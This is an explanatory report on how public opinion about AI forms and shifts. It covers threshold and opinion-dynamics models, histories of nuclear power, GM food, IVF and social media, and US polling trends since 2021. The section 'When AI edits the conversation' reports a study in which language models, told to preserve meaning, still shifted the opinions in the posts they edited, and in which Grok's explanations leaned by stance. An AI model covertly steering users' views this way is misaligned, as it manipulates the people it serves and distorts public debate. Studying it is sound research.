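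Real thresholds are unlikely to be so evenly spaced, so Granovetter also tried a bell curve with an average threshold of 25. When thresholds varied little between people, at most about six of the 100 joined the protest. Once the standard deviation, a measure of this variation, passed roughly 12.2, the number jumped to nearly 100, even though the average threshold was still 25.

The size of a protest also depends on who happens to be there. Suppose that a city's population has the evenly spaced thresholds and that 100 residents gather at random. There is a 37% chance that nobody in the crowd has threshold 0, and a 14% chance that exactly one person has threshold 0 and nobody has threshold 1. So just over half of such crowds would produce no protest or a protest of one person.

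Granovetter concluded that it is risky to infer people's views from what a crowd does. A small turnout at an AI protest is therefore weak evidence that few people care, and a surge in sign-ups doesn't show that many people changed their minds that week.

Macy and Evtushenko (2020), in *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior II*, point out that the original paper contained no empirical test. They also found that some of the fragility comes from assuming that people follow their thresholds perfectly. At Granovetter's critical point, with groups of 100 and strict thresholds, only a quarter of simulated protests drew in nearly everyone. When people occasionally acted before their threshold or held back after it, with an average error rate of 3%, practically every protest reached all 100 within 25 rounds, because someone joined early and filled the gap in thresholds.

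Groups of 1,000 became predictable even faster, while groups of ten stayed unpredictable. If that carries over to politics, the behaviour of a large public should, given time, follow its underlying level of interest fairly well. In a ten-member legislative committee, one member might still determine whether the committee backs an AI bill.

### Views that people hide

Thresholds can also arise because people conceal what they think. In *Sparks and prairie fires*, Kuran (1989) distinguishes a person's private preference, the position they would take in a secret ballot, from the preference they express in public. In his model, people gain approval by siding with the stronger party, but they dislike misrepresenting themselves. They ignore their own effect on the outcome because it is tiny.

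A simple case of Kuran's model shows how a position that everyone dislikes can survive. Suppose 100 employees of an AI company each privately support a pause in development at 0.9 on a scale from 0 to 1. Speaking up for a pause brings approval equal to the share of colleagues who have already done so, plus an honesty bonus of 0.9. Publicly opposing a pause brings approval equal to the share who have not spoken up for one, plus an honesty bonus of 0.1. Speaking up therefore becomes the better choice once more than 10% of colleagues have done so. While nobody speaks up, nobody wants to start, and the company appears united against a pause. If 11 people speak up for whatever reason, the other 89 follow.

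Kuran developed the theory to explain why revolutions surprise people who had good reason to expect them. In September 1977, 16 months before the Shah of Iran went into exile, a CIA study found his position very secure. Ayatollah Khomeini privately doubted that the Shah would fall, and as late as December 1978 his aides were looking for a country that would take him when his French visa ran out. *Now out of Never* gives the same explanation for the collapse of the East European regimes in 1989.

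Any hidden views about AI are harder to locate. The American public doesn't seem to be hiding a general dislike of AI, since many people tell pollsters about it. Hidden dislike is more plausible among people who risk more by speaking openly, such as AI company staff or legislators who rely on the industry's donations. Other people might hide a liking for AI, such as students or artists who happily use chatbots but denounce them to their friends. The theory is hard to use for forecasting because if people hide their views well, researchers will find good evidence of them only after the change has happened.

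### How large a committed minority has to be

Campaigners sometimes hope that a small, determined group can change what everyone else does. Centola, Becker and colleagues tested this in *Experimental evidence for tipping points in social convention* (2018) with 194 people recruited online and divided into ten groups of 20 to 30. In each round, the members met in random pairs, looked at a picture of a face and typed a name for it. Pairs earned money if their names matched and lost money otherwise. Every group soon settled on one name.

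The researchers then added confederates who always used a different name. In the five groups where confederates made up less than 25% of members, an average of only 6% of the others had adopted the new name by the last round. In the other five groups, confederates made up between 25% and 31%, and the new name always won a majority. Where they made up 25% to 27%, between 72% and 100% of the others switched. In one pair of groups, a difference of a single confederate determined whether the new name succeeded.

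The results fit a simple model in which people remember roughly their last 12 meetings and choose the name most likely to match. In large populations the model's tipping point is 24.3%. The results don't support earlier theoretical claims that 10% can be enough.

Centola and colleagues do not expect the 25% threshold to apply everywhere, and there are good reasons not to apply it to AI. The participants had no reason to prefer either name and lost money whenever they stuck with one that their partner had dropped. A person who thinks AI companies are dangerous loses little by disagreeing with a neighbour who loves chatbots. AI also has committed minorities on both sides, while the experiment had only one. The result is probably more relevant to matters of convention, such as whether a school class or an office treats using AI as normal or as cheating.

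### Incidents and growing use: an illustration

The models described so far leave out events. The following illustration adds them crudely, using invented numbers. "Trust" here means the public's average trust in AI systems, on a scale from 0 to 100.

Suppose that ordinary good experience raises trust by 1 point a month and that each reported incident lowers it by 4 points, in line with the asymmetry of trust. Incidents occur at a rate of 0.05 a month for every 100 million users. With $U$ hundred million users, the expected monthly change in trust is

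$$1 - 4 \times 0.05 \times U = 1 - 0.2U$$

| Users | Expected incidents a month | Expected monthly change in trust |
|---|---|---|
| 100 million | 0.05 | +0.8 |
| 300 million | 0.15 | +0.4 |
| 500 million | 0.25 | 0 |
| 1 billion | 0.50 | −1.0 |

In one model, trust rises until use passes 500 million people and then falls, even though the risk to each user stays the same. This happens because everyone hears about every incident. As the number of users grows, each person hears more bad news, while the monthly gain in trust from good experience doesn't change.

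If trust starts at 50 and the technology gains 10 million users a month from zero, trust peaks at 75 after 50 months and returns to 50 after 100 months. A pollster who stopped at month 40 would have seen only rising trust and would have little reason to expect a fall.

Safer systems can postpone the turning point. If developers halve the rate of incidents per user, trust keeps rising until there are 1 billion users. Beyond the turning point, trust holds steady only if the rate per user falls as fast as the number of users grows. If the number of users tripled, a company could truthfully report that its systems had become twice as safe while the public saw 50% more failures. Incidents per user can also increase if each person hands over more tasks.

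In practice, chance would make all this harder to see. With 100 million users, there is about a 55% chance of a year without any incident, so one country could easily have an incident in a year when another with equally safe systems has none.

The result depends heavily on the assumption that every incident lowers trust by the same 4 points. Journalists may lose interest by the twentieth booking failure, or people may get used to such stories, as they have to car crashes. If the loss per incident shrank quickly enough, trust would never start to fall. But an incident that seemed to reveal a new kind of danger might lower trust by much more than 4 points. And if the monthly gain grew with the number of users, because more people had good experiences to report, the turning point could disappear.

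### When AI edits the conversation

The older models assume that people hear one another's opinions undistorted. That assumption fails when a chatbot rewrites a post before anyone reads it. Tsirtsis and colleagues asked nine language models to write or improve social media posts on 13 contested topics, telling them to preserve the meaning of the original. The language models still changed the opinions expressed in the posts, mostly in the same directions. In one of the study's two collections of posts, Gemma 3, an open model from Google, made posts more favourable on every topic except atheism, where it made them less favourable.

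To see what such edits might do to a population, they inserted an AI system into the Friedkin-Johnsen model. People still respond to their own starting view and to their contacts, but what they receive from each contact is an edited opinion:

$$f(x) = mx + (1-m)\nu$$

The number $\nu$ is the opinion towards which the AI pulls all opinions, and $1-m$ is the strength of that pull. This has the same effect as giving everyone an additional contact who always holds the opinion $\nu$.

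Anna and Ben again start at 0.8 and 0.2 and give half the weight to their starting views, and the AI moves every message a fifth of the way towards 1. A single round of editing would raise their average opinion from 0.5 to 0.6. In the long run, they settle at about 0.69 and 0.48, an average of 0.58, because the weight they give their starting views limits the AI's effect. If they give those views only a fifth of the weight, the average rises to 0.72. This shift is more than twice that from one round of editing, because each person passes on an opinion that the AI has already influenced and the AI then edits it again.

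The researchers also simulated a network of about 80,000 Twitter users. They estimated the editing behaviour from Gemma's edits on abortion. When 60% of users had their posts edited, the long-run shift in average opinion was up to 8.9 times the average one-off bias. It was largest when the population was almost evenly divided and the AI favoured the smaller side.

A platform may be able to choose which side of a debate its AI favours. Tsirtsis and colleagues gave 39 posts supporting abortion rights and 39 opposing them to the feature on X that uses the chatbot Grok to explain posts. Grok's explanations supported the post's stance 35% of the time when the post favoured abortion rights, but most of the time when it opposed them. The researchers traced this difference mainly to one line in X's published instructions, where X told Grok to challenge mainstream narratives. Without that line, the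 difference was no longer statistically significant.

None of the study's 13 topics was AI. It is speculation, but if writing assistants made posts about AI slightly more favorable, the companies that build them could shift opinion on their own regulation, perhaps without intending to. The edits in the study were real, though software scored the opinions in them, and the spread of opinions through the network was only simulated. Tsirtsis and colleagues call for a large study of real users.

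### Politicisation and AI in science funding

*The Evolutionary Dynamics of AI, Politicization, Contestation, and Trust in Science Funding* (Ray, 2026) models a public science funding agency that brings in AI while people suspect the agency of political bias. The agency relies on scientists to review one another's grant proposals. The scientists can review as normal, refuse, flood the agency with extra proposals, or both refuse and flood. Members of the public can accept AI review, reject it or go to court. The agency uses more AI when it falls behind and raises reviewers' pay when they refuse to work. Scientists and members of the public tend to copy whichever behaviour is working well for others like them.

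In the baseline simulation, all the scientists end up flooding. The workload rises to 2.5 times its normal level, but AI and human reviewers together can handle only about 1.6 times that level, and the agency's legitimacy, meaning public acceptance of its authority, falls to zero. Ray then roughly doubles the speed at which public acceptance rebuilds the legitimacy of AI review, as might happen if the agency explained and consulted on its work. Legitimacy recovers completely, but the backlog stays exactly the same.

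Ray's model takes the level of politicisation as an input, on a scale from 0 to 1. The agency's legitimacy recovered when politicisation was below about 0.5 and collapsed when it was higher, however quickly the agency could repair its reputation. Near that threshold, chance determined the outcome. In 100 runs from identical starting conditions, legitimacy recovered in 38 and collapsed in 62, and no run changed course later. The outcome also depended on early opinion, with legitimacy surviving when 7% of scientists resisted at the outset and collapsing when 20% did.

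The most useful suggestion from Ray's model for AI governance is that a regulator might use AI to process cases efficiently and still lose public consent, particularly if people think a party controls it. Paying people to cooperate might not help either, since the public in the model can see emergency pay as a bribe. But Ray did not calibrate the model to data, and the 38 to 62 split depends on technical choices. A different way of simulating chance produced five kinds of outcome instead of two. The tipping point of 0.5 can't be compared with any poll, because nobody has measured politicisation on Ray's scale.

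### Many models for one trend

Almost none of these models has been compared with data on attitudes to AI. To fit one, researchers would need to know who listens to whom, how stubborn people are and how far apart two opinions must be before people stop listening, and polls rarely measure any of this.

A trend in a national average is little help in choosing between models, because several models can produce the same trend. In Pew's surveys, the share of American adults more concerned than excited about AI rose from 37% in 2021 to 52% in 2026. That rise could come from stubborn people responding to a run of bad news, from people listening more readily to worried friends, or from the process shown in the later stage of the incident illustration.

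The same two figures are consistent with very different forecasts. If concern keeps rising by 3 percentage points a year, it will reach 67% in 2031. If it is instead approaching a ceiling of 55%, closing the same fraction of the remaining gap each year, it will be about 54.5% that year. The figures for the years in between can rule out some curves, but a model with several adjustable parameters can usually match a handful of data points.

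The models' predictions differ more about individual opinions and behaviour than about average opinion. Under bounded confidence, opinions should form clusters with few people between them, whereas the Friedkin-Johnsen model should leave people spread out, each still leaning towards their earlier view. In threshold models, behaviour can change suddenly while private opinion barely changes. Researchers could look for these patterns with a panel study that recorded people's opinions on a fine scale, their beliefs about their friends' opinions, and their behaviour.

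## What happened with earlier technologies

Polls on AI cover too few years to show where a change in opinion eventually leads, but older technologies have longer histories. American utilities stopped ordering nuclear reactors. Genetically modified (GM) food almost vanished from European shops, while Americans ate it with little objection. In vitro fertilisation (IVF) was a scandal at first and later became routine medicine. Social media kept its users even though the public came to think badly of it. Each of these outcomes has a familiar explanation, but some of the explanations do not fit the timing of events well.

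### Nuclear power: cost and opposition

In 1975, 63% of Americans favoured building more nuclear plants, according to a Harris poll reported in Time (1975). The country had 55 plants, and the Ford administration wanted another 145 by 1985. But opponents were already organising. IEEE Spectrum's *Pragmatic concerns fuel nuclear support* recounts that environmentalists first objected in the 1960s to the heat that plants released into streams. Radioactive waste later became an issue too. In 1976 California barred new plants until the federal government approved a way to dispose of their waste. The next year, police arrested more than 1,400 protesters at the site of a planned plant in Seabrook, New Hampshire.

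On March 28, 1979, a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. Resources' *Public opinion and nuclear power before and after Three Mile Island* reviews more than 40 polls from the following months. Before the accident, supporters of new plants led opponents by 26 points in Harris polls. The lead fell to 1 point just after the accident, recovered to 19 by August and stood at 12 in January 1980. Belief that nuclear plants were safe barely changed. In October 1978, 64% called them very or somewhat safe, and 67% did so the week after the accident. Supporters could point out that the emergency systems had worked, while opponents could say that only luck had prevented a catastrophe. Poortinga and Pidgeon later found much the same pattern with GM food.

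Before the accident, Americans had also turned against having a plant nearby. In October 1978, 56% opposed one in their community and 35% favoured it. Resources found virtually no change afterwards.

The Three Mile Island accident in 1979 came too late to explain why US utilities stopped ordering nuclear reactors. Koomey and Hultman (2011) point out in *Was the Three Mile Island accident in 1979 the main cause* that utilities placed their last order of the era in 1978 and eventually cancelled every reactor they had ordered after 1973. About 40% of all cancellations came before 1979. Electricity demand had grown by about 7% a year until the early 1970s, but the oil shocks cut that to about 3%. Utilities usually aim for 15 to 20% more capacity than they need at peak demand, and by 1975 they had 35% more. Interest rates reached about 20% around the time of the accident, which made it very expensive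 to borrow for plants that took many years to build. Builders had also started many reactors with as little as a tenth of the design finished.

Cost and public opposition are hard to separate completely, because public pressure can lead to safety rules that raise costs. *How we did not learn to stop worrying and love nuclear power* estimates that replacing fossil fuels with nuclear power could have avoided 2.3 million premature deaths, and argues that the accident halted the growth of the American fleet. But Koomey and Hultman note that France, Germany and the United Kingdom also had rising costs and delays, without a comparable accident.

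The clearest evidence that opposition can stop a reactor comes from finished plants. Austria never switched on its completed plant at Zwentendorf because 50.5% of voters rejected it in a referendum in November 1978. On Long Island, utility customers and investors paid about $6 billion for the Shoreham plant, which never entered commercial service. Federal regulators had begun to require evacuation plans after the Three Mile Island accident, and the county refused to take part in one. So the accident mattered, partly because it gave local opponents a new way to block a plant.

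A lasting national majority against new nuclear plants appeared only after the much worse accident at Chernobyl, in Soviet Ukraine, in 1986. Opposition then reached 62%, according to HuffPost's *Energy Solution or Accident Waiting to Happen*. By then American utilities had ordered no new plants for eight years. Rosa reports in *Public Acceptance of Nuclear Power* that in March 1999, 60% still opposed building more plants and 26% were in favour. Yet in a 1994 Gallup poll, 57% favoured using nuclear energy. The two results are compatible, since people may accept existing plants without wanting more. American utilities kept most of their reactors running, with 94 still operating in 2025, down from a peak of 111 in 1990.

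Opinion has since recovered. Pew Research Center's *Support for expanding nuclear power is up in both parties since 2020* (2025) shows that support for more nuclear plants rose from 43% to 59% in five years. Supporters most often gave low carbon emissions as their reason. Gallup's *Nuclear Energy Support Near Record High in U.S.* instead links changes in support to energy prices, and notes that a majority opposed nuclear energy in its polling only in 2016, when gas was fairly cheap. Objections to living near a plant have been more persistent, at 63% in 2001 and 53% in March 2026 (Gallup, 2026).

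Other countries reacted differently to the same events. After Three Mile Island, opposition to nuclear power grew considerably in Canada and Sweden, hardly changed in Japan and West Germany, and if anything fell in France, according to Resources' *The accident heard around the world*. Germany closed its last reactors in 2023, twelve years after the Fukushima accident in Japan led the German government to speed up their closure.

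### GM food: one technology, two publics

American and European regulators made different choices before most shoppers had heard of GM food. In the 1980s the United States decided to regulate the product rather than the process used to make it, so a GM tomato that was as safe as an ordinary one needed no special law or label. A 1990 European directive regulated the process, and let any member state object to a product or provisionally restrict it. *The Regulation of GMOs in Europe and the United States* describes both systems and cites a 1995 survey, taken before the crops arrived, in which 21% of American consumers called genetic engineering a serious health hazard, compared with 39% in the United Kingdom, 57% in Germany and 85% in Sweden.

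People often attribute Europe's opposition to genetically modified (GM) food to mad cow disease. For years the British government denied that infected beef endangered people. In March 1996 it announced that ten people had contracted a fatal brain disease, probably from exposure to infected cattle. American GM soybeans reached Europe later that year, unlabelled and mixed with ordinary ones. *The Regulation of GMOs* describes the scare's influence on European attitudes as impossible to exaggerate, and reports that strong opposition to GM food in Britain rose from 29% in 1996 to 40% in 1998.

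The dates suggest that the beef scandal needed help. European Commission's *Europeans and Biotechnology in 2010* gives the share of people with an opinion who thought GM food should be encouraged:

| Country | 1996 | 1999 | 2002 | 2005 | 2010 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | 52% | 37% | 46% | 35% | 44% |
| Germany | 47% | 42% | 40% | 22% | 22% |
| France | 43% | 28% | 28% | 23% | 16% |
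| Spain | 66% | 58% | 61% | 53% | 35% |

The 1996 survey took place in the autumn, about half a year after the British announcement, and half of Britons with an opinion still supported GM food. Support fell mostly over the next three years, when Greenpeace and Friends of the Earth campaigned against GM food and newspapers wrote about "Frankenstein foods". The beef scandal probably made people readier to believe the campaigners. Issues in Science and Technology's *More than a Food Fight* reports that the public trusted Greenpeace more than the government, and that over a fifth of people thought ordinary tomatoes have no genes. Monsanto, the main American seller of GM seed, spent $1.6 million on advertising in Britain and France in 1998, but the share of British consumers with a negative opinion rose from 44% before the advertising to 51% after it.

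Supermarkets acted before most governments. Iceland, a British frozen food chain run by a member of Greenpeace, dropped GM soy from its own products, and Sainsbury's and others followed. In June 1999 European environment ministers backed a moratorium, and the European Union approved no new GM crop until 2004. From 2000 the EU required a label on any food that was at least 1% GM, but by then shops sold hardly any such food.

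Some Americans suspected that Europe's restrictions on genetically modified crops were protectionist, and The Wilson Quarterly's *Regulating 'Frankenfoods'* raised the possibility that Europe could use its precautionary rules to protect its own producers. *The Regulation of GMOs* finds little evidence that this was the original motive. Europe grew almost no soybeans to protect, the restrictions raised animal feed prices for its farmers, and several of the companies that lost sales were European.

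In the United States, farmers increased the area planted with GM seed fifteenfold between 1996 and 1998. By late 1999 about 60% of food in grocery stores came from GM crops, but only 33% of Americans knew that shops sold GM food at all, so its spread can hardly be called acceptance. Many people disliked GM food when they heard more about it. Pew Research Center found that the share who considered it worse for health than other food rose from 39% in 2016 to 49% in 2018, and its *About half of U.S. adults are wary of health effects* (2020) reports 51% for 2019. By then the crops had been on the market for over twenty years. The main legal result was a labelling requirement, passed by Congress in 2016 and compulsory from 2022.

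*Agricultural Biotechnology and Public Attitudes in the European Union* (Gaskell, 2000) found that Europeans still supported medical uses of biotechnology, so they were not rejecting the technology as a whole. The 2010 survey also asked about two kinds of disease-resistant apple that would need less pesticide. Support was 55% for apples with a gene from wild apples and 33% for apples with a gene from another species, compared with 27% for GM food in general. Apples with a gene from another species involve the same technique as GM food in general, so the mention of pesticides may account for the 6-point difference between them. The 22-point gap between the two kinds of apple suggests that naturalness mattered more than the benefit.

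European concern about GM food seems to have faded, though how far is disputed. In a 2019 survey, 27% of Europeans listed GM ingredients among their food worries. ISAAA's *2019 Eurobarometer Reveals Most Europeans Hardly Care About GMOs* (2019), from a group that promotes biotechnology, presents this as indifference, while GMWatch, which campaigns against GM crops, calls that a delusion. In June 2026 the European Parliament approved lighter rules for plants whose edited genes could have arisen through conventional breeding, according to its *Plants obtained by certain new genomic techniques and their food and feed* (2026). Crops engineered to tolerate herbicides remain under the strict rules. According to ISAAA, the change takes effect two years after the regulation enters into force, which will be almost three decades after the moratorium.

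### IVF: a benefit with a face

In IVF, doctors fertilise an egg outside the body and place the embryo in the womb. Most Americans polled by Harris in 1969 thought that producing "test-tube babies" was against God's will, according to the PBS documentary *Test Tube Babies* (2006). In 1971, Britain's Medical Research Council refused to fund Robert Edwards and Patrick Steptoe, who were developing IVF, partly because it doubted the method was safe.

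Louise Brown, the first child conceived by IVF, was born on July 25, 1978. That August, when the evidence consisted largely of one baby a few weeks old, Gallup found 60% of Americans in favour of IVF and 28% against it. This support came before the births of many healthy children, which people often credit with gradually reassuring the public. The 1969 question was different, so nobody knows how much of the change came before Brown's birth. Anyone could see the benefit of IVF in a photograph of her, and her parents' wish for a child needed no explanation. Her parents had also chosen the risk for themselves, and Chauncey Starr argued that people accept a risk more easily when they choose it. The benefits of nuclear power and early GM crops were harder for the public to see, because a nuclear plant supplies the same electricity as a coal plant and the crops mostly saved money for farmers.

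Acceptance of IVF did not settle what scientists could do with embryos. In 1984, a British committee under the philosopher Mary Warnock proposed that a licensing authority should oversee clinics and that nobody should keep an embryo alive in a laboratory for more than 14 days. In 1985, members of Parliament voted 238 to 66 for a bill to ban embryo research, but it ran out of parliamentary time. Scientists and patients then formed a campaign group, Progress. In April 1990, days before another vote, doctors reported the first pregnancies from embryos screened for inherited disease. This time members supported research by 364 to 193, and the licensing law passed that year, twelve years after the first IVF birth.

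Public confidence in IVF may not depend on having such a regulator. The United States never created a similar licensing authority, yet 82% of Americans told Gallup in 2024 that IVF was morally acceptable. Only 49% considered it acceptable to destroy leftover embryos, so the old dispute has not gone away. In February 2024, Alabama's supreme court ruled that frozen embryos counted as children under a state law on wrongful death. Several clinics paused treatment, patients protested, and within three weeks a conservative legislature and governor had given clinics legal protection. Politicians can find it very hard to take away a technology once many families depend on it.

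### Social media: widely disliked and widely used

In Pew's surveys, the share of Americans who thought technology companies had a positive effect on the country fell from 71% in 2015 to 50% in 2019. By 2020, 64% said social media had a mostly negative effect. Russian interference in the 2016 election had damaged the companies' reputations before March 2018, when newspapers revealed that the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica had obtained data on tens of millions of Facebook users. Many people date the change in attitudes to that revelation, and the timing is roughly right, but many Republicans were angrier about the removal of conservative posts.

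Hardly any of this led people to use the technologies less. In 2018 about a quarter of American Facebook users told Pew that they had deleted the app from their phone in the past year. Yet the share of American adults who used Facebook was 68% that year and 69% in 2021.

One reason is that people who quit alone lose out when everyone else stays. Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2023), in *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps*, asked more than 1,000 American college students what it would take for them to give up TikTok for four weeks. On average they wanted $59. But they would pay an average of $28 to have everyone at their university, themselves included, give it up. It would therefore be a mistake to count them as satisfied customers or to expect them to quit. Job applicants who use chatbots only because their rivals do may be in a similar position.

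Legislators took years to respond. Britain proposed rules on harmful online content in 2019, passed the Online Safety Act in 2023 and began to enforce its main duties in 2025. The European Union adopted its Digital Services Act in 2022. In the United States, the Senate passed a child safety bill by 91 to 3 in 2024, but the House let it lapse without a vote. The American public was not pressing very hard either. Pew found that support for more regulation of technology companies fell from 56% in 2021 to 44% in 2022.

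Child safety campaigns got faster results in some places because they concerned particular children. In Britain, 14-year-old Molly Russell took her own life in 2017 after seeing large amounts of material about self-harm, and her father became a leading campaigner for regulation. Australia's parliament took about a week in November 2024 to pass a law keeping under-16s off major platforms, although researchers still disagree about how much harm social media does to teenagers in general.

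### When opposition stops a technology

| Case | Benefit the user could see | Substitute | Where opponents could block it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear power, US | Little | Coal and gas | Plant licences, evacuation plans |
| GM food, Europe | Little | Ordinary crops | National governments, supermarkets |
| GM food, US | Little | Ordinary crops | Few places |
| IVF | A child | Adoption, for some | Research funding, embryo laws |
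| Social media | Friends, entertainment | Few, if friends stay | Few places before new laws |

A visible personal benefit protected IVF and social media, but a technology can spread without one. GM food offered American shoppers almost no noticeable benefit, yet it ended up in most of their groceries. The difference between the US and Europe depended more on who could block it. One worried government could delay a European approval, and a supermarket could change its supplier. Opponents of social media had no comparable way to intervene, at least until legislatures acted.

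GM food and nuclear power were easy to refuse because substitutes were available. Europeans who avoided GM soy could eat other food, and a utility that cancelled a reactor could burn coal. Air pollution from coal killed people, but those deaths drew much less attention than a nuclear accident.

A concentrated and identifiable harm helps a technology's opponents, even if the technology did not cause it. Campaigners against GM food had no confirmed victims to point to, but they could point to the victims of mad cow disease and to the officials who had falsely reassured the public about beef. If this pattern holds for AI, an unrelated failure by a technology regulator could also damage confidence in AI rules.

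These conditions suggest that opponents of AI will have more success against data centers than against software. A data center needs land and a permit, while a chatbot can reach millions of people without a local council's approval. Gallup found that seven in ten Americans oppose a data center in their area, more than oppose a nuclear plant. Even a successful campaign against a data center might only move it elsewhere.

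### How far the comparison goes

*Let's think about slowing down AI* (Katja Grace, 2022) uses nuclear power and GM food, among other examples, to argue that societies can hold back technologies with large economic value. That seems right, but the nuclear example is weaker evidence if falling demand caused much of the slowdown, and GM crops kept spreading worldwide while Europe refused them. In *AI Needs You* (2024), Verity Harding, a former head of policy at Google DeepMind, draws a more hopeful lesson from IVF, using the Warnock committee to show how public deliberation can settle limits that people accept. The committee's task was easier in one respect, because it could set a 14-day limit on embryo research that inspectors could check, whereas nobody has found an equally clear limit for a general AI system.

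In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor compare AI to electricity and the internet, and argue against restricting access to it the way governments restrict access to nuclear material. If they are right, a country is unlikely to form a single opinion of AI, just as people aren't simply for or against electricity. People who expect AI to exceed human abilities reject the comparison because electricity doesn't pursue goals.

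Choosing four technologies for their different outcomes also makes it easy to find conditions that fit, because there are more conditions than cases. Hindsight makes each outcome look more predictable than it was. In 1975, a forecaster with good polling data would have expected many more American reactors than were built. A fairer test would pick technologies without knowing how they turned out and include some that caused brief alarm and are now forgotten.

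AI also changes faster than any of the four earlier technologies. The GM soybeans on sale in 1999 were much the same as those of 1996, so Europeans had time to reach a settled view of one product. People can also become attached to a chatbot, as they did not to nuclear reactors or GM crops. Social media users formed attachments too, but mostly to one another.

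## Repeated surveys of opinion on AI since 2021

Pew Research Center has asked Americans almost the same question about AI six times since November 2021. Respondents say whether the increased use of AI in daily life makes them more concerned than excited, more excited than concerned, or equally concerned and excited. McClain and Park give the results for every year:

| | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
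|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All adults: more concerned | 37% | 38% | 52% | 51% | 50% | 52% |
| All adults: equally both | 45% | 46% | 36% | 38% | 38% | 37% |
| All adults: more excited | 18% | 15% | 10% | 11% | 10% | 9% |
| More concerned, ages 18–29 | 31% | 29% | 42% | 39% | 47% | 55% |
| More concerned, ages 30–49 | 34% | 34% | 48% | 47% | 48% | 51% |
| More concerned, ages 50–64 | 41% | 43% | 59% | 56% | 52% | 47% |
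| More concerned, ages 65 and over | 43% | 45% | 61% | 59% | 56% | 59% |

Nearly all the rise in national concern came between December 2022 and August 2023. Pew ran the December survey about two weeks after OpenAI released ChatGPT, when few people had tried it. Since 2023 the national figure has stayed within 2 points. Changes that small could be due to chance, since the latest survey alone has a margin of error of 1.8 points, according to Pew Research Center's *American Trends Panel Wave 195* (2026). Pew's 2021 question was worded slightly differently and described AI as "computer programs", but the result hardly changed when Pew dropped that phrase in 2022, so the wording does not explain the jump a year later.

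Although the national figure has been flat since 2023, concern has risen by 13 points among adults under 30 and fallen by 12 points among those aged 50 to 64. In 2023 the older group was 17 points more concerned than the younger one, and by 2026 it was 8 points less concerned.

The membership of an age group changes as people grow older, so its opinion can shift without anyone changing their mind. About five of the twelve birth years in the under-30 group of 2026 were too young for the 2021 survey. If the share more concerned than excited had stayed at 31% among the other seven, it would have to be about 89% among the newcomers for the group to reach 55%. That is hard to believe, so many young adults must have become more concerned.

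Democrats and Republicans converged in their concern about AI over the same period. Pew Research Center's *Republicans, Democrats now equally concerned about AI in daily life* (2025) reports that the share of Democrats who were more concerned than excited rose from 31% in 2021 to 46% in 2023 and 51% in 2025. Among Republicans, the share fell by 9 points after 2023, to 50%. In the Rutgers surveys, confidence in AI fell among Democrats and rose among Republicans.

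Hearing more about AI doesn't seem to be enough to raise concern. Pew Research Center's *AI in Americans’ lives* (2025) found that 47% of adults had heard a lot about AI, up from 26% in 2022. The share was 33% in the 2023 survey (Pew Research Center, 2026). Concern jumped between 2022 and 2023, when awareness rose 7 points, but did not rise as awareness grew another 14 points.

General concern about AI doesn't always rise when more people expect it to reduce the number of jobs. Between 2024 and 2026, the share of people aged 50 to 64 who thought AI would lead to fewer jobs rose from 69% to 72%, while general concern in this group fell from 56% to 47%. Among adults under 30, both increased, with the share expecting fewer jobs rising from 61% to 73%.

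### Series that worsened later

In other American survey series, opinion of AI worsened most two years later than in Pew's. Gallup and Bentley University ask whether AI does more harm than good, more good than harm, or equal amounts of each. The share answering "more harm" fell from 40% in 2023 to 31% in 2024 and 2025, then rose to 39% in 2026, according to Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026) and its earlier reports. Trust in businesses to use AI responsibly rose from 21% in 2023 to 31% in 2025, then fell to 27%.

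Young adults' opinions of AI worsened earlier than everyone else's. The share of people under 30 who answered "more harm" rose from 27% in 2024 to 36% in 2025, while the national figure did not change, and then rose to 47%. Gallup noted at the time that the 2024 improvement had come mostly from people over 30. Pew also found that concern fell among people over 50 between 2023 and 2025. The two series therefore agree more closely by age group than in their overall figures.

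Quinnipiac University's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports a sharper change. The share of Americans who thought AI would do more harm than good in their day-to-day lives rose from 44% in April 2025 to 55% in March 2026. The share expecting more good than harm fell only from 38% to 34%, while the share with no opinion fell from 18% to 11%. Much of the rise may therefore have come from people who previously had no opinion rather than from people who had expected more good.

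A smaller series helps to date the change. Napolitan News Service's *Survey of 1,000 Registered Voters* (2025) gives three results for whether voters think AI programs like ChatGPT are good or bad for America. "Good" led by 1 point in June 2023, 20 points in July 2025 and 1 point again that December. If other Americans' views changed in the same way, opinion began to worsen in the second half of 2025. The decline may have stopped by early 2026. The Annenberg Public Policy Center found no change between spring and summer 2026 in what Americans expected of AI over the next decade, with 39% expecting a negative effect on the country and 18% a positive one.

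### How the questions produce different trends

These results could all be correct, because the pollsters asked different questions. Suppose 20 people in every 100 think AI's good and harm are nearly balanced, and a year of bad news moves them from slightly favourable to slightly unfavourable. Quinnipiac offers no middle answer, so its "more harm" figure would rise by 20 points. Many of the same people would tell Gallup, both before and after, that the harm and good were equal, so Gallup might record no change. In 2026, 52% of Gallup's respondents chose a middle answer, as did 37% of Pew's.

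That can't be the whole explanation, because Gallup's figure rose by 8 points between 2025 and 2026 even with a middle answer available. Another difference is that Gallup and Quinnipiac ask people to judge AI's effects, while Pew asks how they feel about it. Someone who was already more concerned than excited in 2023 can come to think much worse of AI without changing their answer to Pew.

Pew's question also combines two feelings that can change independently. Americans aged 65 and over are the most likely to tell Pew that they are more concerned than excited. But in the ABC News, Washington Post and Ipsos poll of October 2026, covered by The Pulse of NH, 53% of people aged 40 and over called AI bad for society, compared with 65% of those under 30. Quinnipiac asked about concern and excitement separately. In its oldest group, people born between 1928 and 1945, 50% were not excited at all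 about AI, compared with 26% of those born since 1997. The oldest group was no more likely to be very concerned (31%, compared with 35% of the youngest). One possible reason for the difference between the polls is that some older people may be counted as "more concerned than excited" mainly because AI does not excite them. Quinnipiac's samples for single generations are small, so this is only a plausible reading.

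The effect of the answer options is easiest to see when pollsters ask about roughly the same thing. Over eight months of 2026, four polls asked Americans how AI affects, or will affect, their own lives. Fox News' *Voters see AI as a risk to privacy and paychecks* describes one of them, an April poll of registered voters.

| Source and month of poll | Main answers offered | Negative | Positive | Other answers |
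|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gottfried and colleagues, February | Positive, negative, equally both | 31% | 23% | 46% |
| Quinnipiac University, March | More good, more harm | 55% | 34% | 11% |
| Fox News, April | Helps, hurts, makes no difference | 30% | 26% | 43% |
| The Pulse of NH, October | Good, bad | 49% | 50% | About 1% |

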